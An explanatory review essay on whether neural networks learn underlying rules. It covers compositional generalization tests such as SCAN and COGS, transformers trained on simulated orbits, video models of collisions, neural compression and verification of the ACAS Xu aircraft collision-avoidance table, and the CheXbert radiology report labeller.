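SCAN and COGS continue a dispute that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn began in 1988. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", because the same rules combine the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and argued that neural networks lack it and so are not plausible models of the mind. Some critics replied that human thought is less rule-like than this suggests, and others that more sophisticated networks can be systematic. A central question is whether systematicity has to be built in. Rule-based programs have it by design, as Kim and Linzen point out, while a standard network can acquire it only through learning, its inductive biases or both. A network that became systematic through training would show that networks can be systematic, but not that people become systematic in the same way.

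### Practice on many small grammars

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, offered such a network. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, replaces training on one language with practice on 100,000 small ones:

1. A program generates a random grammar. Four words each stand for one symbol, and three others act as functions that repeat or rearrange symbols.
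2. The program uses the grammar to produce 14 instructions with answers, and 10 new instructions.
3. A transformer receives the 14 examples and a new instruction as a single input, and produces an answer.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the answer closer to the target, and the process continues with other grammars.

Word meanings change from one grammar to the next, so the transformer has to work them out from the examples in its input rather than memorise them. Its weights stay fixed during testing.

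Lake and Baroni tested the transformer and 25 people on a grammar that the transformer had not practised. In one version, "wif" means a green circle, "lug" means a blue one, "fep" turns the circle before it into three, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. So "wif fep kiki lug" gives blue, green, green, green. People gave the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the right answer was longer than any in the examples. The transformer scored 82.4% and 77.8% when the researchers sampled from its possible answers. Its best run made no errors when it always gave its most likely answer.

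The model matched people closely partly because Lake and Baroni deliberately included typical human mistakes among the training targets, at about the rate people made them. The more important result is that a standard transformer could learn new words from a few examples and combine them correctly.

For SCAN and COGS, the method uses practice tasks made by swapping the meanings of words of the same type. The error rate fell from 99.27% to 0.22% on "jump" commands in SCAN, and from 6.08% to 0.87% on the 18 word-based kinds of test in COGS. But the swaps provide the information that "jump" is the same type of word as "walk", which ordinary SCAN training lacks.

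The method still got every answer wrong on SCAN's length test and on the three kinds of new structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that it works when a new task resembles the practised tasks but does not by itself extend to unpractised forms of generalization.

### How many different combinations training includes

Ordinary training can also succeed if it includes enough variety. Patel and colleagues expanded SCAN with invented verbs that behave like "walk", without enlarging the training set. "Jump" still appeared only by itself in training. With enough extra verbs, both transformers and recurrent networks became almost perfect on the withheld "jump" commands. In a version with 100 ordinary verbs and ten that appeared only by themselves in training, the best transformer scored 94.5% on commands using those ten.

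The extra verbs helped only if they appeared in enough combinations. The networks struggled when 60% of the verbs appeared in just one longer command each. Patel and colleagues found that as the number of verbs grew, the network's internal representation of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs, which may be why the network began to apply the same rules to "jump".

Moisio and colleagues extended this idea to sentence structure. They added other kinds of noun phrase to COGS, while phrases like "on the mat" still modified only objects. The table gives transformers' accuracy when such phrases modified subjects. Each row includes the additions from the rows above it.

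| Added to training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Subjects such as "a dog eating a bone" | 6.2% |
| Objects of the same form | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row uses 60% more data than the original training set, which gave a score of 2.1%, so the amount of data does not explain the improvement. Verb tenses add no variety to noun phrases, and their small effect was well within the variation between runs. Phrases like "eating a bone" helped more once they modified both subjects and objects, presumably because these examples show that the same phrases can fill either role. The last gain is harder to interpret because, apart from their labels, the invented phrases have almost the same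 logical form as "on the mat", so similarity to the test cases may have helped as much as variety did.

Moisio and colleagues conclude that new structures are no harder for transformers than new words when training offers equal variety of both. Besides the COGS experiment, their evidence comes from 120 versions of SCAN. Accuracy on a new verb and on two kinds of new structure rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as training included more items of the same type. But the COGS experiment is the better test of their claim, because each new structure in SCAN had its own marker word and one simple example in training, which made learning it much like learning a new verb.

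The number of combinations matters as well as the share used in training. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot learned three-word commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robot always trained on a third of the possible commands. It succeeded on 85.1% of the commands it hadn't trained on when it trained on 60 of 180, and on 29% when it trained on 16 of 48.

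In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained ordinary networks to reproduce the outputs of a small hidden network. Each task combines several modules, each a set of weights in the hidden network. There are 560 ways to choose 3 modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose 6 from 32. Networks trained on some combinations generalized to the rest, and the number of training combinations they needed grew more slowly than the total. Larger networks also did better, although Patel and colleagues had found that larger transformers overfitted on SCAN with few verbs.

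Redhardt and colleagues stress that training has to cover the range of tasks. Every module must appear, and no group of modules may appear only in isolation from the others. SCAN's "jump" test breaks a similar condition, because "jump" never appears with another word in training. Redhardt and colleagues also used a looser standard of success than rule recovery. They counted a network as generalizing if its outputs accounted for over 95% of the variation in the correct answers, which allows small errors everywhere.

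The same pattern appears in image recognition. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that more varied training data led models to generalize to new combinations, but more data alone did not. Large pretrained vision models did better than chance on such combinations but were far from reliable.

### Pretrained language models

Pretraining on ordinary text has not removed these failures in smaller language models. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes 2022 work by Qiu and others in which larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse, after further training on tasks like COGS. Models given examples in their input improved with size, but smaller models with further training still beat them.

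In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two open language models from 2024, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on the same tests. After standard training on correct answers, the models scored 12% and 18% on SCAN's length test, no better than the best recurrent network of 2017. They scored 69% and 78% on "turn left", compared with 90% in that earlier study. Rewarding the models for correct complete answers raised the length scores to at most 23%. When Fu and Liu allowed several attempts per command, the two kinds of training gave similar results, so the rewards mainly made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already produce.

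On COGS, the models scored between 81% and 84%. A model could reach 85.7% by solving all 18 word-based kinds of generalization and none of the three with new structures, so these averages don't show whether the models could handle new structures at all. They are also weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable and could write a short program for SCAN's five rules.

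## Orbits and collisions generated by a physics simulator

A physics simulator uses laws of motion to compute positions or video frames, which serve as labels. A network trained on these labels may predict motion accurately without having learned the laws.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained on simulated orbits recovers the underlying rules. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each next position.

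The transformer predicted orbits well in solar systems it had not seen. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet has not moved. At 100 steps, it was about 1,000 times smaller. These comparisons are more informative than the headline figure of over 99.99% of the variation in position explained, because planets move so little between most observations that repeating the last position would explain more than 99.8%.

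### From orbits to forces

Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

To test whether the transformer would use this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to output forces. They first gave it the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions and repeated the search on five samples.

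| Sample | Formula fitted to the predicted forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of the formulas resembles Newton's law, and three don't include distance. The search itself works, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

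Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples were random sets of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned transformer made the predictions. The formulas more likely changed between samples because no short formula describes the transformer's predictions well.

The comparison was also unequal because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which the transformer could not work out from the positions, since a planet's mass hardly affects its own path. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses can be worked out from the motion of both bodies. The fitted formula was then m₁/exp(r), which is still wrong, so hidden masses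 can't be the whole explanation.

A smaller test used three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received the positions from five solar systems and ten force values per system, with no indication that the values were forces. Most of their estimates for the remaining points were poor, but current models are much stronger.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is one of many quantities that depend on a system's state, meaning everything about its past that matters for its future. Vafa and colleagues introduced the inductive bias probe to cover such quantities more generally. They fine-tune copies of a network on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the state, then check whether the copies' predictions for other inputs also depend only on the state.

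Their simplest example is a marker on a line with five positions. The marker starts at position 1, and each move takes it one position right (R), takes it one position left (L) or leaves it in place (S). Both R R L and R S take it to position 2, while R R takes it to position 3. Each invented task assigns 0 or 1 to every position at random. The table shows correct predictions in four such tasks.

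| Task | After R R L (position 2) | After R S (position 2) | After R R (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probe has two measures:

- **Respecting state** is how often a network gives the same prediction for two inputs with the same state. In the table, the two columns for position 2 agree in all four tasks.
- **Distinguishing state** is how often it gives different predictions for two inputs with different states. Positions 2 and 3 differ in two of the four tasks, which is the most one can expect on average from random assignments.

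Both measures are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always outputs 0 is perfectly consistent across inputs with the same state but never distinguishes inputs with different states, while random guessing does the reverse.

On the five-position line, the transformer's most likely next move was always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that made no errors on the flip-flop task, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures. In the board game Othello, 99.9% of the transformer's top moves were legal, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

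The invented orbit tasks used simple formulas involving the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

### Design choices that favour forces

The transformer had little need to represent forces to fit the orbit data. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. Their program computed the positions from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time and contains no force term. A network that fits ellipses and one that calculates gravity would predict the same positions for every orbit in the data.

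Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for design choices that would lead a transformer to forces. They identified three:

1. **Continuous coordinates.** The original transformer divided each coordinate into 7,000 ranges and treated each range as an unrelated symbol. Training only partly recovered which ranges were close together, which makes distances hard to compute. Using the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem.
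2. **Noise in training.** With continuous coordinates, small errors built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network much more stable.
3. **A short memory.** Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two, so the researchers let the network see only those.

For a short time step Δt and a star at the origin, the calculation is approximately

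rₜ₊₁ = 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ − GM Δt² rₜ/|rₜ|³

Here rₜ is the planet's position at step t and M is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A network given a long list of past positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

Liu and colleagues tested how accurately a linear formula could calculate each kind of quantity from the network's internal activity, with a score of 1 being perfect.

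| Positions visible to the network | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer memory also predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing between the two by accuracy would favour the ellipse.

The remedy depends on a simplification in Liu and colleagues' data, where the star always had the same mass. If its mass can vary, two positions no longer determine the next, because a heavier star bends the path more. A network limited to two positions therefore could not solve the original task, which requires inferring the star's mass from the orbit.

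In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the coordinate symbols and long memory but built in other physical structure. The version that calculated how the bodies moved relative to each other predicted orbits best. The version that did best when fine-tuned on a few forces used positions relative to the star and an extra training target that linked each planet's movement to changes in the network's internal activity. Its average agreement with the true direction of the force was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for an ordinary transformer, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. Even the better score is low, given that the force simply points towards the star, and it comes from a single pretraining run.

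### Whether the law was not learned or not reused

The probe measures how a network behaves after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning may itself destroy what the network had learned. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear readout from an unchanged network. On 50 out-of-distribution test sets, the correlation with the true force was 0.91 for the readout and 0.05 after full fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, information about speed and distance, but not mass, was harder to find inside the network.

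The fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass, and this lack of variety may explain much of the damage. Symbolic regression on the readout also failed to recover Newton's law. It gave 1/r² plus a correction that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses. Moreover, a network does not necessarily use the information that a readout can find in it. In the Collatz experiments, a readout worked even on an untrained network.

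Results on Othello are further evidence that a network can fail the probe and still reuse what it has learned. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to say which player had more pieces on the board. A transformer already trained on Othello games reached 95.6% accuracy, while one that started from random weights reached 75.4%. Yet the transformer trained on games had scored no higher than the other on either measure of the probe.

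Failing the probe therefore shows that a network does not consistently rely on the state when it learns new tasks from a few examples, but the network may still have learned something about the state or the law. The transformer in the orbit experiments contained approximate information about force, but nobody has shown that it used this information to predict orbits. The failure matters most to someone who wants to reuse an orbit predictor to calculate something else.

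### Simulated collisions on video

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had learned physical laws by changing the conditions of the motion, without fine-tuning the models. They trained video diffusion models, which turn random noise into video in repeated steps, on simulated scenes with simple shapes. In the basic scenes, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball fell along a curve. The model was given the first three frames and generated the rest.

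For balls moving at constant speed, the largest model trained on 3 million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 when speeds and sizes were within the training range. This was almost perfect, since the same measurement on the true videos gave an error of 0.010. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data and larger models did not reliably reduce this error, even though the rule is only that the ball keeps its speed.

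Results were better for new combinations of objects. Each scene in this test contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues kept ten of these for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically wrong.

| Combinations in training | Wrong-looking videos, familiar combinations | Wrong-looking videos, new combinations |
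|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Training on a wider variety of combinations helped, as it did in the command languages. But the number of training videos rose with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data. Plausibility is also a looser standard than rule recovery, because a video can look plausible and still be wrong in detail.

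### How the model matches training cases

Kang and colleagues argue that the models imitate similar training videos, much as GPT-2 seemed to rely on nearby cases in arithmetic. When training included only slow and fast balls, medium-speed balls in the generated videos tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the training ranges. When the gap between the ranges was smaller, the balls usually kept the correct speed. In collisions, the model did well on combinations of speeds missing from training if training examples surrounded them, but made large errors outside that region.

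To find out which features determine the match, the researchers trained models on features that always occurred together, then tested them on new combinations. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a square. It relied on colour rather than the shape visible in the first frames, although no object in the training videos ever changed shape.

In similar tests, colour had the strongest influence on the model, followed by size, velocity and shape. The evidence is clearest for shape, which each of the other three overrode. Colour also clearly overrode velocity. After training on fast blue balls and slow red ones, the model made slow blue balls move much too fast. The preference for size over velocity was slight, and the model could usually combine colour and size correctly.

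The project page *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* reports that, for collisions in new ranges, adding the objects' numerical states slightly increased the error and adding a text description increased it much more.

### Video models in 2026

Models can also make errors under familiar conditions when one event depends on another. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) trained models on simulated videos of five balls bouncing in a box. Models that generated all frames together became less accurate as the videos and their chains of collisions grew longer. With a single ball, accuracy stayed stable at every length, so video length was not the cause.

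Accumulated drift can't explain the decline either, because the researchers restarted the simulator from the generated video every few frames and measured only the errors made since then. Generating the video in short blocks, each based on the earlier ones, kept the error low and nearly constant. Adding layers also helped, but using more than about 50 noise-removal steps did not. Diaz Chao and colleagues prove that when the first frames fully determine the future, a perfect model could recover the whole video in one noise-removal step. Repeating that step therefore doesn't supply the longer calculation that a chain of collisions requires, but generating the video in order does, much as written steps help a transformer with deduction.

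Large video models trained on ordinary footage still have difficulty with basic mechanics. *Apple-π* (2026) tested five video models and six combined image-understanding and generation models on 400 scenes with falling, sliding and colliding objects. The best video model, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473 out of 1 across generating the motion and other tasks, such as copying numbers from the picture and choosing the right formula. Wan2.2, HunyuanVideo-1.5 and VBVR-Wan2.2 scored between 0.149 and 0.201 on generating the motion itself.

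Of the three models, only Wan2.2 scored lower on scenes that combined several laws than on any group of single-law scenes. *Apple-π* does not separate speeds and sizes seen in training from new ones, so its scores can't show whether these models avoid the failure that Kang and colleagues found outside the training range.

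## Two attempts to replace a working rule system: aircraft collision avoidance and radiology reports

When researchers train neural networks to add numbers or compute simple orbits, they mostly want to learn about networks. In two other cases, developers wanted a network to replace an existing rule system, one that steers drones away from other aircraft and one that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports.

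### How the collision-avoidance table works

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each second, it chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

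The designers did not write these choices by hand. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which an action a in state s leads to each possible next state s′ with a known probability. A computer then works backwards to give every action a score, which in its standard form is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, which is low for near-collisions and for disruptive alerts. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in each. The scores go into a table. In flight, the system finds the stored state nearest to the current one and picks the action with the highest score.

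The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that removing states in regions where the scores change smoothly still left 120 million states with five scores each, or over 2 GB. That was too large for certified aircraft computers, and approving new hardware is slow and expensive. A version under 120 MB would have been small enough.

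### Compressing the table into networks

*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed replacing the table with a neural network. The 2018 study trained its network on the entire table, as in one of the Dutch tort-law experiments. The network did not have to generalize to new entries, but it had to fit 600 million numbers with about 600,000 weights.

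In many states the two best actions have nearly equal scores, so a small numerical error can change the advice. A network trained with ordinary squared error reproduced only 72% to 74% of the table's turning advisories. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty for underestimating the best action's score or overestimating the others, which raised the share to between 90% and 94%. The resulting network took up 2.4 MB, and its advice differed from the table's in 2.02% of states, about 2.4 million.

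The overall figure looks good partly because most states are easy. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five widely used ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of the states that were clear of conflict, but on only 57% to 70% of those that required a turn. The lower figures may exaggerate the networks' errors, because the networks may have learned from a different version of the tables. The tables in this comparison have about 449 million states in total, far more than the one that Julian and colleagues compressed.

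The single large network also took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues therefore used 45 small networks instead, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. They tested the small networks in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise.

| Version | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
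|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| 45 networks | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| With one penalty computed separately | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| Also trained with in-flight adjustments | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first set of small networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty that stops the system from ending an alert too early. It applies only when the aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, so the scores jump at the edge of that region, and networks fit such jumps badly. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the networks' output with an explicit formula.

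The other cause was that the modified training penalty had widened the gap between the scores of the best action and the next best. Designers tune the system by adjusting the scores in flight, and with the wider gap these adjustments no longer changed the advice as much as they should. The networks had learned to pick the right action without reproducing the scores that another part of the system relied on. After both repairs, the networks' near-collision rate was about the same as the table's.

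### What the Reluplex proofs covered

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that can sometimes prove that a network never gives bad advice, which simulations can't do. Each hidden unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units have positive inputs, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can analyse. But 300 hidden units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so Reluplex splits the problem into cases only when it has to. It searches for an input that breaks a chosen property. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the chosen region, including those between table entries.

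Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on most of the 45 networks and others on just one. Boniol and colleagues later checked the same ten properties against the five tables, one for each previous advisory.

| Property | Result for the networks | Tables on which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, slow intruder, "clear of conflict" scores well enough | Proved for 41, unresolved for 4 | 2 of 5 |
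| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never scores worst | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 2 of 5 |
| 3 and 4. With an intruder straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 | 5 of 5 |
| 5. With an intruder close and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 | 3 of 5 |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Unresolved for 1 | 3 of 5 |
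| 8. With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 | The only relevant table |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in other specific regions | Each proved for 1 | 5 of 5 |

Property 8 is the clearest case of compression introducing an error, because the table satisfies it and the network does not. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. They judged the failures of property 2 acceptable, since the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. They also note that their software used rounded arithmetic, so its results are not fully guaranteed.

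Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties verified on networks are false for the tables, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Reluplex never proved property 7 for any network. It proved property 5 for only one network, and three of the tables satisfy that property. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, but Boniol and colleagues used a version of the tables that keeps only the chosen advisory, so they must have tested these properties in a different form.

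Even if all ten properties held, the network might still differ from the table in the many states that they don't cover.

### Collisions in simulated flight

A system can satisfy every property of this kind and still cause a collision, because the outcome depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft move. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed whole encounters, assuming perfect sensors, a drone that follows each advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

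Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Take all states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and have no vertical separation.
2. Calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and keep only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
3. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins.

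To keep the search finite, Bak and Tran rounded each state to a grid before running the networks. They then replayed the collisions they found, this time without rounding. Within about a minute, the search usually found a collision that also occurred with the original networks.

In one example, a slow drone began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but still could not get out of the way. In another, the drone had already left the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. In a third, the intruder's measured direction jumped from −180° to 180° as it passed directly behind the drone. Both angles represent the same direction, but the network received very different numbers and switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

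Random testing rarely finds such cases. In batches of 1.5 million random encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft flew at the same height, and 0.07 when their relative height was changing. They also used their method to prove safety under narrower conditions, showing that the version with rounded inputs never caused a collision when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second.

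Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the original table, so their results don't show that compression made the system unsafe. The table covers the same range of distances, so in the first example it could not have reacted earlier, though it might have chosen a better turn. The third example is the most likely to have been caused by the networks, since a table can store the same advice for −180° and 180°. The table had about as many near-collisions as the final networks in Julian and colleagues' simulations, but those simulations included sensor noise and other complications. Replaying Bak and Tran's collisions with the table would settle whether compression caused them.

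### Using the table where the network is wrong

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposed a hybrid system that can guarantee agreement with the table by storing the correct answer wherever the network fails. According to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the developers fixed both speeds and the time to loss of vertical separation, and divided the remaining inputs into 304,000 boxes. In each box, verification software checked whether every advisory the network could give matched the table. The system uses the stored table entries in boxes where the software could not confirm this, and the network everywhere else.

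The best networks in that study agreed with the table about 95% of the time. In one version, the stored entries took up only 162 kB, but the networks alone needed about 122 MB, more than the limit Julian and colleagues had suggested for the whole system.

Christensen and colleagues used much smaller networks on two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They ran the networks on all of the tables' entries, over 38 million, and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In the best designs, the networks were right on at least 97% of entries, and the stored corrections eliminate the remaining errors. A network and its corrections together are more than ten times smaller than the table for one system and almost a thousand times smaller for the other. But the real ACAS tables are up to 10,000 times larger than these simplified ones.

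The box method also covers inputs between table entries, while Christensen and colleagues' method gives guarantees only at the entries. The narrower guarantee is enough if the aircraft rounds its measurements to the nearest entry before running the network, as the original table look-up does.

Both methods guarantee only that the hybrid matches the table. If the table would steer a drone into a collision, so would the hybrid.

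Exact compression has since weakened the case for using a network. Boniol and colleagues converted each table into a binary decision diagram, which is like a flow chart of yes-or-no questions with identical branches merged. Each 944 MB table shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, or about 12 MB for all five, with no change in the advice for any stored state. On a desktop computer, the diagrams took 0.45 microseconds on average to give an answer, while the networks took 1.58.

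The diagrams achieve this partly by leaving out the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores to choose an action when several intruders are nearby, so the diagrams work only for encounters with one intruder. Adding the scores would make them much larger. The networks of Julian and colleagues still have the advantage of outputting scores.

### Aviation standards for machine learning in 2026

*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* sets out a safety case for a machine-learned ACAS Xu. Its core argument, as Christensen and colleagues explain it, is that the table is the formal specification, so complete agreement with the table counts as exhaustive verification. This fits the approach of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which asks in its guidance for evidence that a model behaves correctly across its whole operating range, including rare cases.

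The rules for machine learning in aircraft are still unfinished. Christensen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, relied on the second issue of EASA's guidance because a proposed third issue was still open for consultation. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are also preparing a joint standard, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. Slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming that August.

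According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the first version will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. A network that copies a fixed table fits this description.

### Rules for reading radiology reports

Developers of image-recognition models for chest X-rays need to know what each image shows, and this information is usually in a radiologist's written report. The CheXpert labeller, a rule-based program from 2019, converts these reports into labels. For each condition, it searches for words from a hand-made list, analyses the grammar of the sentences containing them, and applies rules to decide whether the condition is present, absent or uncertain. If it finds no mention of the condition, it leaves the label blank.

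The ACAS Xu table defines the right answer, but these rules only approximate their target, which is the label a doctor would give. For example, the program recorded a fracture as present in "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture" because the wording did not match any of its negation patterns.

In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained BERT in two stages to do the same job. The first stage used about 190,000 reports labelled by the rules, with some set aside for checking. The second used 1,000 reports labelled by two radiologists. The final model, CheXbert, started from a version of BERT trained on medical text, and its second stage also included copies of the radiologist-labelled reports, reworded by machine translation into German and back.

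They tested each version on 687 reports from a different institution, using one radiologist's labels as the correct answers and another's as a human benchmark. The score, F1, combines precision P, the share of a program's findings that are correct, with recall R, the share of correct findings that it detects:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Smit and colleagues calculated this for present, absent and uncertain findings, and averaged the results over 14 categories.

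| Labeller | Source of training labels | F1 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | None (hand-written rules) | 0.743 | 0.719–0.764 |
| BERT | Doctors only | 0.705 | 0.680–0.725 |
| BERT | Rules only | 0.755 | 0.731–0.774 |
| BERT | Rules, then doctors | 0.775 | 0.753–0.795 |
| CheXbert | Rules, then doctors, with reworded copies | 0.798 | 0.775–0.816 |
| Second radiologist | | 0.805 | 0.784–0.823 |

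### How a copy can correct its source

The network trained only on the rules' labels scored slightly higher than the rules, though the intervals overlap. An appendix to the study shows that the network got eight more labels right than the rules did, out of 9,618 (687 reports with 14 categories each). It did better on absent and uncertain findings but worse on present ones.

Individual cases show how a network can improve on its training labels. The rules missed the misspelling "cariomegaly" (for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart), but the network recognised it. The network also correctly labelled a condition that "cannot be entirely excluded" as uncertain. The rules handle most such phrases correctly and fail only on unusual wording. If a network learns the general pattern but not these exceptions, its labels for them will match the doctors' rather than the rules'. A network can also generalise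 wrongly. This one labelled "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema" as uncertain, probably because of the "and/or".

The network copied errors that the rules made consistently. Both the network and the rules failed to recognise a "mildly enlarged heart" as cardiomegaly, and both recorded a support device as present when the report described the removal of a line. The doctors' labels helped correct these errors. CheXbert got 131 more labels right than the rules and improved the score in 12 of the 14 categories. The largest gain was for pneumonia, where F1 rose by 0.151. Scores for lung lesions and lung opacity fell slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance.

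Adding the rules' imperfect labels to the doctors' labels still improved the score, from 0.770 for a network trained on the doctors' labels alone to 0.798 for CheXbert, with the same medical pretraining and reworded copies. CheXbert was also faster than the rules, taking 3.7 hours to label all the reports on one processor core, while the rules took 36 hours.

CheXbert's score was only 0.007 below the second radiologist's, but this comparison relies on a single doctor's labels as the truth. CheXbert also no longer shows what is possible, since general-purpose language models can now label a report from written instructions, without training on rule-generated labels.

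### When a departure from the rules is an error

If a safety case uses the ACAS Xu table as the specification, every departure from the table counts as an error, even a helpful one. Julian and colleagues describe two simulated encounters in which the networks avoided a near-collision that the table did not. In one, the networks alerted seven seconds earlier, and in the other they advised a different direction. The researchers attribute this to the networks' smooth interpolation between table entries. But smoothing can also remove distinctions that matter, as it did with the penalty for ending an alert early.

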